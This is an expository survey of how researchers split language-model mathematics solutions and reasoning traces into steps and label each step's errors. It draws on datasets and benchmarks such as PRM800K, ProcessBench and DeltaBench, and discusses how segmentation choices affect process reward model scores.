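# Segmenting model solutions into steps and classifying step errors

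## What step labels are, shown on one graded solution

Step labelling is a way of grading a worked solution piece by piece. A language model solving a mathematics problem usually writes out its working before giving an answer. A program can easily compare the final answer with the known one, but checking the working takes more effort because a person or another model has to read it. The grader divides the working into steps and gives each step a verdict, called its label. A step can be a sentence, a line or a whole paragraph, as long as it receives a single label. Some schemes have only the labels "correct" and "incorrect", some add a middle value, and some also name the kind of mistake. Researchers use step labels to measure how well models reason and to train other models to grade solutions.

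### Why the final answer is not enough

A solution can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. For example, cancelling the two 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate one of six ways in which models arrive at correct answers through bad working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a case from an actual model solution. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly finds that he uses six masks a day. It then multiplies six by two to get the correct answer, 12, but justifies this step with the false statement that "there are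 2 days in a day".

Solutions that reach the correct final answer despite an error are much more common on harder problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the earliest error in solutions from twelve openly available models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found an error in 3.5% for grade-school problems (the GSM8K collection), 18.8% for competition problems (the MATH collection), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems.

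Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, labelled solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. In eight of these, the false step was part of an approach that was only exploratory or that the model repaired before concluding. In seven it was a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the quantity the question asked for. Only the remaining two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. *ProcessBench* has no such breakdown, so its 51.8% is the share of correct answers with a flaw anywhere in the working. The share that depend on the flaw is probably a good deal smaller.

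Even the strongest models sometimes reach right answers through bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning, and gave them to larger models. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, reasoned unsoundly in 12 of 25. Because the questions were chosen to provoke this failure, the figures show that it persists in capable models but are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

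A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains a mistake but not where it is, and a long solution may fail because of a single line. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a credit assignment problem. A grading model trained only on right and wrong final answers has to infer where each failed solution went wrong. On hard problems, most attempts contain an error, so another "wrong" label adds little information.

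A capable model asked to grade a whole solution may not check its steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on solutions with valid answers but deliberately damaged reasoning. The models gave full marks to between 17% and 48% of these solutions, although they solved the original problems almost perfectly. Some of the damage consisted of deleting or reordering steps, which a lenient grader might forgive, and human graders did little better than chance on the deletions. Still, the models' written reasoning often showed them working out the answer themselves and then confirming that the solution contained it.

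### Where step labels came from

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected an early set of human step labels on GSM8K. They showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a "major mistake". Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later steps counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

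The purpose was to compare two kinds of training signal. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines outcome supervision as feedback on the final result and process supervision as feedback on each step. In the DeepMind experiments, a model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model that learned to imitate full human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with correct answers, however, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the second's. These last two figures are rough, ranging from 7.9% to 31.7% and from 4.8% to 18.0% depending on whether both raters or only one had to see the error. Still, they show that two models with nearly equal scores on final answers may not reason equally well.

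Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to the harder MATH problems on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A label is positive if the step is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct but makes no progress, and negative if it is wrong or unreasonable.

The "PRM" in the name stands for process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution. At the end of each step, OpenAI's PRM estimates the probability that the step is correct. The researchers multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution, then chose the highest-scoring of many attempts at the same problem. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, the chosen solution had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when they used a model trained only on final answers.

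The term has a second meaning. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some researchers use it for a model that estimates the chance of still reaching the right final answer from a given point. Step labels like those in PRM800K describe the step itself, and a step's correctness doesn't determine its effect on that chance. A true statement that leads nowhere may lower the chance of success, while a mistake that the solver is likely to notice and fix may barely affect it.

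Human labelling on this scale is expensive, and much later work replaced some or all of it with automatic methods. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these methods. But *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of step labels on frontier models' solutions to open-ended problems, still relied on human annotators, who spent more than 500 hours on it.

The material to be graded has changed too. The solutions in PRM800K are short and orderly, but a reasoning model is trained to write out long working before it commits to an answer. That working, including false starts and corrections, is its reasoning trace. (Uesato and colleagues used the phrase more broadly in 2022, for the written steps of any solution.) The basic questions of step labelling already arise on a short solution, where they are easier to see.

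### The greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000

One problem in PRM800K asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, the largest whole number that divides both. 20! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The usual method is to write each number as a product of primes and, for every prime they share, keep the smaller of the two powers. 200,000 = 2⁶·5⁵, while 20! contains 2¹⁸ and 5⁴. The smaller powers are 2⁶ and 5⁴, so the answer is 64 × 625 = 40,000.

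A model that OpenAI built from GPT-4 wrote a solution in 16 steps and answered 320,000. The table condenses the steps. The label column shows what the human labeller recorded in January 2023, and the last two columns come from checking the arithmetic.

| Step | Content | Label | Correct? | Relies on step 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the goal: the largest integer that divides both numbers | neutral | yes | no |
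| 2 | Proposes to factor both numbers into primes and compare | neutral | yes | no |
| 3 | 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴ | negative | no | – |
| 4 | 20! is the product of the integers from 1 to 20 | none | yes | no |
| 5 | Plan: for each prime up to 20, count its multiples | none | yes | no |
| 6 | There are 10 multiples of 2 | none | yes | no |
| 7 | There are also 5 multiples of 4, 2 of 8 and 1 of 16 | none | yes | no |
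| 8 | The power of 2 in 20! is 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18 | none | yes | no |
| 9 | There are 4 multiples of 5, so the power of 5 is 4 | none | yes | no |
| 10 | There are 6 multiples of 3 and 2 of 9, so the power of 3 is 8 | none | yes | no |
| 11 | There are 2 multiples of 7, so the power of 7 is 2 | none | yes | no |
| 12 | 11, 13, 17 and 19 each have one multiple, so each has power 1 | none | yes | no |
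| 13 | 20! = 2¹⁸·3⁸·5⁴·7²·11·13·17·19 | none | yes | no |
| 14 | Rule: take the lowest power of each shared prime | none | yes | no |
| 15 | The shared primes are 2 and 5, with lowest powers 9 and 4 | none | result false | yes |
| 16 | 2⁹·5⁴ = 512·625 = 320,000, given as the answer | none | result false | yes |

Steps 1 and 2 are neutral because they are true and sensible but only set the task up. Step 3 is false. Its first equality is wrong, since 200,000 is 2·10⁵, while 2⁵·10⁴ is 320,000. The second equality, 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴, is correct, but it carries the error forward, so the exponent of 2 is 9 instead of 6 and the exponent of 5 is 4 instead of 5.

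For most of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step, which here is step 3, so steps 4 to 16 have no labels. The labeller also rated four alternative third steps that the model had proposed. One reached the same false factorisation using a factor tree, with an extra line of working, and was also labelled negative. The other three were labelled neutral. The labeller spent a little over four and a half minutes on the whole task.

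The mathematics in the unlabelled part is mostly good. Steps 4 to 13 work out the prime factors of 20! without using 200,000, and step 14 states the general rule correctly. None of these eleven steps depends on step 3.

Steps 15 and 16 would not. Step 15 compares the powers of 2, which are 18 from step 13 and 9 from step 3, and keeps the 9. The procedure is right, but it relies on a false premise, a premise being any earlier step or given fact that a step relies on. For the prime 5, steps 3 and 13 both give a power of 4, so step 15 keeps 4. The power in step 3 should have been 5, but 4 would still have been the smaller of the two. Only the wrong power of 2 from step 3 therefore affects the answer. Step 16 then multiplies correctly and gets 320,000, the number that step 3 had wrongly equated with 200,000.

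A grader could reject this answer without knowing the right one, since no factor of 200,000 can be larger than 200,000. But neither that check nor a single score for the whole solution would locate the mistake. OpenAI's PRM gave this solution a score of about 0.011, which on Lightman and colleagues' definition means roughly a 1% chance that every step is correct. Fifteen steps at 0.98 and one at 0.015 would multiply to about that figure, but so would sixteen steps at 0.75. Only the separate step scores show whether the low overall score comes from one step or from all of them.

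### What the example leaves the grader to decide

The 16 steps in the table come from line breaks, because OpenAI had trained the model to start each step on a new line. A finer division would split step 3 at its second equals sign, separating a false equation from a true one. A coarser division might combine steps 6 to 8, which together count the factors of 2. It might also combine steps 1 to 3, in which case two harmless sentences would share step 3's negative label.

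The choice of labels matters even for steps that nobody disputes. If the only labels were "correct" and "incorrect", step 1, which restates the question, would get the same label as step 8, which computes something the solution needs.

If labelling stops after step 3, eleven correct steps go unrecorded. Uesato and colleagues used a rule that labels these steps "incorrect", because it gives that label to every step from the first major mistake onwards.

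A grader who continues past the first error and judges each step separately has to decide whether steps 15 and 16 are errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) uses a grading prompt, written for a Claude model acting as judge, that tells the judge not to count a step as an error if its own reasoning is sound and only the earlier result it starts from is wrong. Both steps pass under that rule. Yeadon and colleagues, who record only the first error, look for a step that commits to a false claim. If their test were applied to the steps after step 3, both steps would fail, because the lowest powers are not 9 and 4 and the greatest common factor is not 320,000.

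Step 3 is wrong under any rule, but its error type is less clear. The model could have made a calculation slip while rewriting 200,000 in powers of ten, or it could have misread the number. The step opens with "I know that" and shows little working, so it could also be a false statement from memory. The text supports "calculation error" most directly, because the error is in an equation. The other two types are guesses about how the model came to write that equation, and a grader using them needs a rule for when such guesses are allowed.

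## Cutting a written solution into steps

Before anyone can label a step, someone has to decide where it ends. Zheng and colleagues point out in their survey of process reward models (PRMs) that the field has no principled way to do this. Most researchers cut at line breaks or other fixed markers. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a badly placed cut can make a PRM mark down valid reasoning. The methods below all assume a finished solution that runs in one direction, unlike a reasoning trace that backtracks. They differ mainly in whether the solver writes the breaks or someone adds them later.

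### Breaks that the solver writes

To get one step per line in PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues prompted a model with a few examples of the format, collected its solutions to MATH problems, and kept those with correct final answers. They then trained the model on these solutions for a single pass, solely to teach it the format. A program can split the resulting solutions at line breaks without altering the text. But this method requires being able to train the model, so a grader can't use it on solutions from someone else's model. A line can also contain more than one inference, as step 3 in the example above shows.

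Without special training, a grader can cut a solution at the line breaks the model writes. *PDCR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about images, describes simple rules of this kind as the more common approach, because they need few resources and work with any model. A popular version cuts at double line breaks, the blank lines between paragraphs. Its weakness is that step size depends on how each model formats its text.

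Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, measured how uncertain models were about the answer after each step. The prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the program cut only at blank lines. Mistral-7B often followed the instruction literally, so the program treated several steps as one. The study excluded problems with fewer than two usable steps, which removed 185 of Mistral's 1,319 grade-school problems (14.0%), compared with 0.2% for a Llama model. Cutting at single line breaks instead would have raised the median number of pieces from 2 to 8 for Mistral and from 7 to 25 for a Qwen model.

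*Hard2Verify* has the solvers mark their own steps. The prompt requests a formal proof with every step between an opening and a closing tag, and no text outside the tags. This makes the step boundaries clear and works even with models that outsiders can't train, but the solver still decides how much to put into each step. Three models each answered 80 problems, and the researchers kept 200 of the 240 solutions after removing those with undesirable qualities, such as a few long, dense steps or degenerate text. The benchmark therefore leans towards solutions that divide well. The remaining solutions contain 1,860 steps, about nine each. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more steps than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models' shares of correct steps may be based on steps of different sizes.

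### Breaks that someone adds afterwards

The models that wrote the solutions in *ProcessBench* had different styles, and Zheng and colleagues found that double line breaks divided the solutions unevenly. Some solutions had so many breaks that the pieces were short and logically incomplete, while others had so few that one paragraph combined several parts of the argument. Annotators looking for the first wrong paragraph would have had trouble applying one standard to both.

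The researchers therefore re-cut the solutions into steps before annotation. They replaced all line breaks with spaces, then asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to insert double line breaks without changing the content. The model changed the content in under 0.5% of cases, so they discarded every solution whose final answer had changed. In the finished benchmark, the average number of steps ranges from 5.1 for error-free grade-school solutions to 8.9 for flawed solutions in one of the Olympiad-level sets.

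Their published example is a solution that finds the foci of an ellipse. The original has eleven blocks separated by blank lines. Two are bare formulas, and another starts mid-sentence with "where". The new version has four paragraphs, which cover the equation and its centre, the distance to the foci, their coordinates, and the answer.

A filter on final answers can't catch every change that re-cutting might make. If the re-cutting model dropped a reason but kept the answer, the solution would pass. *ProcessBench* counts a missing necessary justification as an error, so the re-cut could create an error that wasn't in the original. The labels would still fit the published text, because the annotators read the re-cut version, but they would unfairly count that error against the model that wrote the original.

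A program can also cut at the end of each sentence. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), which counts the steps in model answers, needs special rules for abbreviations, formulas, lists and code, and must then identify which sentences are reasoning steps. Its rules and a language model gave different results in 46 cases, mainly for final-answer lines, bare list numbers such as "12.", and wordy remarks about procedure.

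A single sentence may contain several claims. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines a step by its content, as a single operation such as one calculation or one logical deduction. In the example above, step 7 counts the multiples of 4, 8 and 16, so it would become three steps. Smaller steps show exactly where a mistake is and make its type easier to name, but they require more labels, and someone has to judge what counts as a single operation.

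*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) treats any run of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, as a valid step for training a PRM. The researchers hypothesised that steps don't need to be meaningful on their own, because many steps in Math-Shepherd, an automatically labelled dataset, lacked coherence. Their method aims for about 16 steps per solution, since most solutions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd have fewer than 20.

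*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts a solution wherever the chosen token had a low probability, which indicates that the model was unsure what to write next. The threshold is set so that about 2% of tokens become cuts. These cuts tend to fall inside formulas, at the choice of a noun, or where the model settles on its answer. The model's confidence was particularly high at line breaks, so they are a poor guide to steps if steps are supposed to mark decisions.

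Both methods label a step by letting a model continue from the cut and checking whether it reaches the right answer. Arbitrary cuts may be good enough for estimating the chance of success this way, because a model can continue from anywhere, even the middle of a formula. But a person would struggle to judge whether half an equation is correct, so labels for correctness need steps that each make a claim.

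### Checking a cut

Three checks catch most bad cuts.

The first is that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original text. A program can test this after removing spaces and line breaks from both versions. It should also treat different formula delimiters as equal, since the model that re-cut the ellipse solution replaced dollar signs with bracket commands. Any remaining mismatch points to text that the model added, dropped or reworded. A procedure that excludes headings or other sentences as "not steps" fails this check unless it keeps them as unlabelled text.

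The second check is that each piece holds one inference. A piece fails if one part of it could be right while another is wrong. Step 3 of the greatest-common-factor solution fails because its first equality is false and its second is true. But applying this test to every equals sign would split a routine simplification into a dozen steps, so a dataset builder needs a stated limit, such as treating an uninterrupted chain of arithmetic as one calculation.

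The last check is for fragments that give the labeller nothing to assess, such as a list number, a heading, or the words "we have" without the formula that follows. Joining a fragment to the text it introduces is better than deleting it, because the pieces will still add up to the original. Counting the solutions that end up as a single piece is also worthwhile. Cochran examined a sample of 100 Mistral solutions, of which the study's rules had excluded 14. Cutting at single line breaks would have split each of the 14 into at least two pieces.

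### How step size changes the error rate

Suppose a step is wrong with probability *p*, and a grader cuts it into *k* equal parts whose errors are independent. Let *q* be the probability that any one part is wrong. The original step is correct only if all *k* parts are correct, so

(1 − *q*)^*k* = 1 − *p*, and therefore *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*k*).

With *p* = 0.10 and *k* = 4, *q* is 1 − 0.9^(1/4), or about 0.026. The step error rate falls from 10% to 2.6%, although the solver's text is unchanged.

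The share of solutions with an error does not change when the grader merges or splits steps. The table shows what happens when the grader does this to a solution with eight steps, each wrong with probability 0.10.

| Steps in the solution | Chance that a step is wrong | Expected number of wrong steps | Chance that the solution has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.4% | 0.69 | 57.0% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 0.76 | 57.0% |
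| 8 | 10.0% | 0.80 | 57.0% |
| 16 | 5.1% | 0.82 | 57.0% |
| 32 | 2.6% | 0.83 | 57.0% |

The step error rate varies by a factor of thirteen, but the expected number of wrong steps barely changes. It rises slightly only because a large step with two mistakes counts as one wrong step.

Real errors aren't independent, but this has little effect on the rate if every wrong step contains exactly one wrong part. The rate after a cut into four would then be 2.5% instead of 2.6%. The effect is larger if the grader also marks parts as wrong when they rely on a mistake. Suppose the mistake is equally likely to be in any of the four parts, and every later part of that step depends on it. On average 2.5 of the four parts are then wrong, so the rate falls only to 6.25%.

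Two step error rates are therefore comparable only if the steps are of similar size. Solution error rates are safer to compare, as long as graders find the same mistakes under both ways of cutting the solutions. Step size also affects how hard it is to locate an error. *ProcessBench* asks for the exact paragraph with the first mistake. A grader who picks a paragraph at random from a flawed solution has a one in eight chance of being right if there are eight paragraphs, but one in 32 if there are 32.

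### Why multiplying step scores favours fewer steps

OpenAI's PRM scores a solution by multiplying its step probabilities, which are at most 1, so each additional step lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Five steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.90, and twenty give 0.67. The twenty-step solution would rank below a five-step solution with steps at only 0.93 each, which scores 0.70.

Part of this penalty is fair, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. If a PRM adjusted its scores perfectly to the size of each step, cutting a step into smaller ones wouldn't change the solution's score. A step scored 0.9 would become four parts scored about 0.974 each, which multiply back to 0.9. But if the PRM gives each part 0.95, the product drops to 0.81, and the solution scores lower only because it was cut more finely.

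*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) illustrates the same effect by deleting a step. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 multiply to 0.4536. Removing the step scored 0.7, with the other scores unchanged, raises the product to 0.6480, whether or not the argument needed that step. In practice, a PRM rescores the shortened solution and may lower the remaining scores enough to cancel the gain.

Zheng tested how often the effect changes a selection by deleting a step from one solution and putting the shortened version into a pool of 32 candidates. The experiment used seven scoring models and two problem sets to compare the product with the geometric mean, which takes the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores to correct for the number of steps. The selection changed more often with the product in all 14 combinations of model and problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically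 significant in eleven. For a PRM from the Qwen family, the difference was small and uncertain. On the original pools, that model chose a correct answer to 447 of 500 grade-school problems under either rule. On 500 MATH problems, it chose 372 correct answers with the product and 369 with the geometric mean.

Lightman and colleagues also found little practical difference between the product of the step scores and the lowest step score. With neutral steps counted as positive, selecting by the product gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time, and selecting by the minimum 77.6%. With neutral steps counted as negative, the minimum led by 77.8% to 77.4%. They acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Their candidates all came from one model trained to use one layout, which probably kept the bias small. If all candidates have the same number of steps, the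 product and the geometric mean rank them identically.

A geometric mean of the step scores can hide a serious mistake in a long solution. One step scored 0.05 among four scored 0.98 gives a mean of 0.54, but among nineteen scored 0.98 it gives 0.84. Taking the minimum score avoids this dilution, but a solution with more steps is more likely to contain one with an undeservedly low score. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that using only the last step's score works poorly for PRMs trained on human labels such as PRM800K, and much better for those trained on automatic labels such as Math-Shepherd's.

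Step scores can have a length bias too. *CoLD* (2025) tries to remove the part of a PRM's score that comes from a step's length instead of its content, partly by subtracting a penalty for longer steps. If long steps get higher scores and the product also favours solutions with few steps, both biases would favour a solution written in a few long paragraphs over the same solution written in many short lines.

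### Experiments that vary the cut

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tests PRMs on altered step boundaries by merging steps, splitting steps and inserting noise in *ProcessBench* solutions. It measures each PRM's F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on error-free ones. An ordinary PRM, which reads from left to right, lost 7.5% of its score on average, while one that also reads the solution backwards lost 5.2%.

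These losses are relative. In absolute terms, on a scale of 0 to 100, the ordinary PRM lost about 1.9 points on average, and between 0 and 6 points depending on the problems and the training method. Some versions scored only 5 or 10 points to begin with, so they could not have lost many. The averages also combine all three kinds of damage, so they can't show whether merging is worse than splitting.

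*StepMathAgent* (2025) comes closer to a test of step size alone. In its system, a language model cuts a solution into steps and then grades them. All five models tested cut longer steps than people did. The researchers also had GPT-4o cut solutions into about 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps. As the number of steps increased, its scores first moved closer to human scores and then away from them. Very fine cuts seem to make grading harder for a model, perhaps because each step has too little context.

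Step size also matters in training experiments, although these don't measure whether the labels are right. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains models to write less by penalising steps that contribute little, where each step is a block of a fixed number of tokens. The trained model solved 83.6% of a set of 500 MATH problems with blocks of 150 tokens and 86.5% with blocks of 350. But on the 2024 AIME, a school competition, going from 350 to 650 tokens reduced accuracy from 34% to 29% and lengthened the average answer from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens.

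*ToolPRM* (2025) found that finer steps worked better for grading the requests that models send to software tools. Its finest-grained PRM was the most accurate on both single steps and whole sequences of requests. These requests have a fixed structure, so the result may not carry over to mathematical prose.

Liu and colleagues tested their low-confidence cuts by using PRMs to choose among several solutions to the same problem. Their better PRM beat two earlier ones in three of four comparisons, and its training data took less than 70% as many resources to produce. But the PRMs also differed in their training data, so the cuts may not fully explain the improvement.

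The results from *StepMathAgent* and the fixed-block experiment both favour medium-sized steps, but neither gives a size that a grader could copy. In Cochran's runs, a typical Qwen solution to a MATH problem was about 470 tokens long, so blocks of 350 tokens would cut it into just two steps.

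## Segmenting long reasoning traces that backtrack

The methods in the last section suit solutions in which each step builds on those before it, but reasoning traces often backtrack. The model may guess an answer, calculate with it for a while, go back to check it, try another method and only then correct its mistake. A grader has to divide this text into steps and also decide how to treat mistakes that the model later retracts.

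### What backtracking changes

Labelling every step of a long reasoning trace is slow. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at every blank line. The average trace had 14 pieces for a grade-school problem, 95 for a MATH problem and 469 for an AIME problem. GPT-4o-mini took about 0.85 seconds to tag each piece with its role, such as "verification", which adds up to more than six minutes for an average AIME trace.

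Much of that text comes after the model has found the answer. Belkhiter and colleagues interrupted models after every step and made them give their best answer so far. On problems that the models eventually got right, they could already answer correctly after about a third of their steps, on average. Checks and concluding remarks became much more common from that point on, and the models sometimes drifted away from the right answer before returning to it. (Whether a repeated check is itself a fault is a matter for a later section.)

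The first error in a trace can also come late. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first mistake in failed traces on hard mathematics problems. More than 60% of these mistakes came after the 50th step, though the paper elsewhere reports more than 70%. A labeller who reads from the top will therefore usually approve at least fifty steps before finding a mistake.

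Process reward models (PRMs), which score individual steps, have trouble with repaired mistakes. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) compares two sets of solutions that all have correct final answers. In one set every step is correct, while in the other the model makes a mistake and then fixes it. A PRM from the Qwen family accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. Skywork's PRM accepted 93% and 59%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd accepted 79% and 27%. A PRM is right to give the mistaken step a low score, so part of this drop is an error only if the score for the whole solution should reflect where the trace ends up.

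Automatic labels based on whether a continuation reaches the right answer can also be wrong, because the continuation may repair a wrong step. Yang, He and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions this way with two different continuation models. The two sets of labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often as solutions got longer. Labelling about a million steps took roughly 23,040 GPU-hours, or almost a minute and a half of GPU time per step.

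### Ways to cut a trace

Cutting at blank lines seems to be the most common method for traces too, according to a review by Belkhiter and colleagues. But Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that blank lines can fall inside a piece of code, a multi-line derivation, or a list of cases.

Wang and colleagues' system has several models judge a trace and combines their findings into one verdict. It splits the trace at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so a derivation whose lines end in formulas stays in one step. This can hide a correction, because a false equation on its own line ends up in the same step as a following paragraph that starts with "Wait". Wang and colleagues treat this rule as a stopgap until someone trains a model specifically for segmentation.

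Blocks of a fixed number of tokens don't depend on the model's formatting. But they work even less well for correctness labels in a reasoning trace than in a finished solution, because an error and its retraction may fall in the same block or different ones by chance.

Another option is to cut at cue words that suggest a change of mind, such as "wait" or "reconsider". Yang, He and colleagues tried a version that also merges short pieces, and compared it with cutting at blank lines. They used four PRMs to pick a correct answer from ten attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, where at most two of the ten were correct. Changing the cuts changed each PRM's number of correct picks by at most one out of 30 problems. Their own PRM did best, picking correctly on 16 problems with cue words and 15 with blank lines. This is a weak test of the boundaries, because their method ranks a solution by the score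 of its last step alone.

Cue words also don't reliably signal a correction. In one trace that *Beyond the First Error* prints in full, three consecutive steps open with "Wait". The first two repeat the mistake, and only the third fixes it.

The model that writes the trace can also mark its own steps. Belkhiter and colleagues consider prompting for a special marker unreliable, because models haven't trained on this task, and wasteful, because the markers add tokens. Yang, He and colleagues instead trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 2,000 published traces, which they first re-divided in the same way as *ProcessBench* so that each step held one distinct unit of reasoning. The trained model divides its traces as it writes them, but this doesn't help to segment existing traces from other models.

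A grader can have a second model divide such a trace, provided the pieces reproduce the original exactly. Wang and colleagues decided against this because a model may divide the same long trace differently on different runs and may alter the text while copying it. He, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid the copying in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* They first cut each trace at blank lines and number the pieces. GPT-4 then groups the pieces into larger sections by giving only the numbers of the first and last piece in each, along with a short summary. GPT-4 doesn't output the trace itself, so it can't change the wording. A program only has to check that the ranges leave no gaps and don't overlap. The grouping may still vary between runs, and a section can begin only where the original had a blank line.

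Three of the papers report on AIME traces of almost the same length, so the effect of the method is easy to see.

| Method | Problems | Tokens per trace | Steps per trace | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every blank line (Belkhiter and colleagues) | AIME 2022–24 | about 13,000 | 469 | 28 |
| Blank line after the end of a sentence (Wang and colleagues) | AIME 2026 | 13,025 | 154 | 85 |
| Breaks from a model trained to place them (Yang, He and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 12,908 | 26 | 500 |

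Different models wrote these traces, so formatting habits account for some of the gap. Even so, one isolated wrong step would give an error rate of 0.2% in the first row, 0.6% in the second and 3.8% in the third. Wang and colleagues give this caveat about their own result, in which the judges flagged 8,711 of 295,453 steps (2.9%).

### DeltaBench

He et al. used their sections to build DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 human-labelled traces from three early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The set has 562 problems in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 in general reasoning. An average trace has 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, or about 276 tokens per section.

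Each section is meant to cover one sub-task, such as analysing the problem or verifying a result. If GPT-4 puts more than 50 pieces into one section, the procedure divides that section again. He et al. chose sections over smaller steps because many smaller steps contribute little, and a person would have to review every one.

Annotators gave each section four tags:

- **Strategy shift** records whether the section introduces a new method, and at which step.
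- **Usefulness** records whether the reasoning can help lead to the right answer.
- **Correctness** records whether the section contains any error. If it does, the annotator notes the step where the first one occurs, explains it and writes a correction.
- **Reflection** records whether the model reconsiders its work in the section, where it starts to do so, and whether the reflection is correct.

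This scheme separates several properties of a section that a single label would combine. A section can be correct but useless, for instance when it explores a valid method that doesn't help solve the problem. It can also contain an error that a later section corrects.

The annotators, 29 of them in mathematics, held master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant fields. Three annotators worked on each trace and two reviewers checked it. Five more people spot-checked the dataset. The work cost about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 in total.

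He and colleagues had first used programs and model judges to select traces that had probably gone wrong, so DeltaBench can't be used to estimate how often reasoning models make mistakes. Of the mistakes in mathematics, 25.3% were reasoning errors, 15.7% were misunderstandings and 15.4% were calculation errors. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ's mistakes but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's.

On average, 27% of sections were not useful, and 67.8% of the models' reflections did not lead to the right answer. Both figures would probably be lower in a sample with more successful traces, since both tags depend on reaching the right answer.

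Language models were poor at finding the errors. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of those tested in early 2025, had an F1 score of 40.8 out of 100. It found 57% of the wrong sections, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. Reasoning models had no advantage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4 and o1-preview scored 27.0. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own traces than on those of other models. Models that read the whole trace at once did worse as traces got longer, and most of them recognised calculation errors more easily than badly chosen strategies.

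The best PRM scored 29.2 when He and colleagues counted a section as wrong if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. With a percentile cutoff, the same PRM scored 46.5, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. He and colleagues think the second score overstates the PRM's ability, because this cutoff always flags a fixed share of sections. The comparison between PRMs and other models therefore depends heavily on the cutoff.

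Models from 2026 do only slightly better. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 43.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.9 for three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b that debate their findings. They also use a balanced score, which combines the share of wrong steps a model catches with the share of correct steps it accepts. On this score, GPT-5.4 got 61.8 on DeltaBench and 83.9 on the written proofs in *Hard2Verify*, while Opus 4.6 got 58.4 and 73.7. Traces seem harder to grade than finished solutions, though the two benchmarks also differ in subject matter and in how their annotators labelled errors.

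### Whether a corrected error still counts

Suppose a model writes a false equation, uses it in the next step and withdraws it in the step after that. The rule that Uesato and colleagues used for short solutions would mark everything from the false equation onwards as incorrect, including the withdrawal. This would penalise the model for correcting its mistake. *Beyond the First Error* and *InT* each replace this rule, for different purposes.

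**Steps after an error can be correct.** Yang, He and colleagues judge each step in light of the earlier ones. A step is wrong if it contains an error of its own or builds on an earlier error. They call the second case error propagation. (A later section discusses whether such steps should count as errors.) A step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct. They call this error cessation. The final step is correct only if its answer matches the known one.

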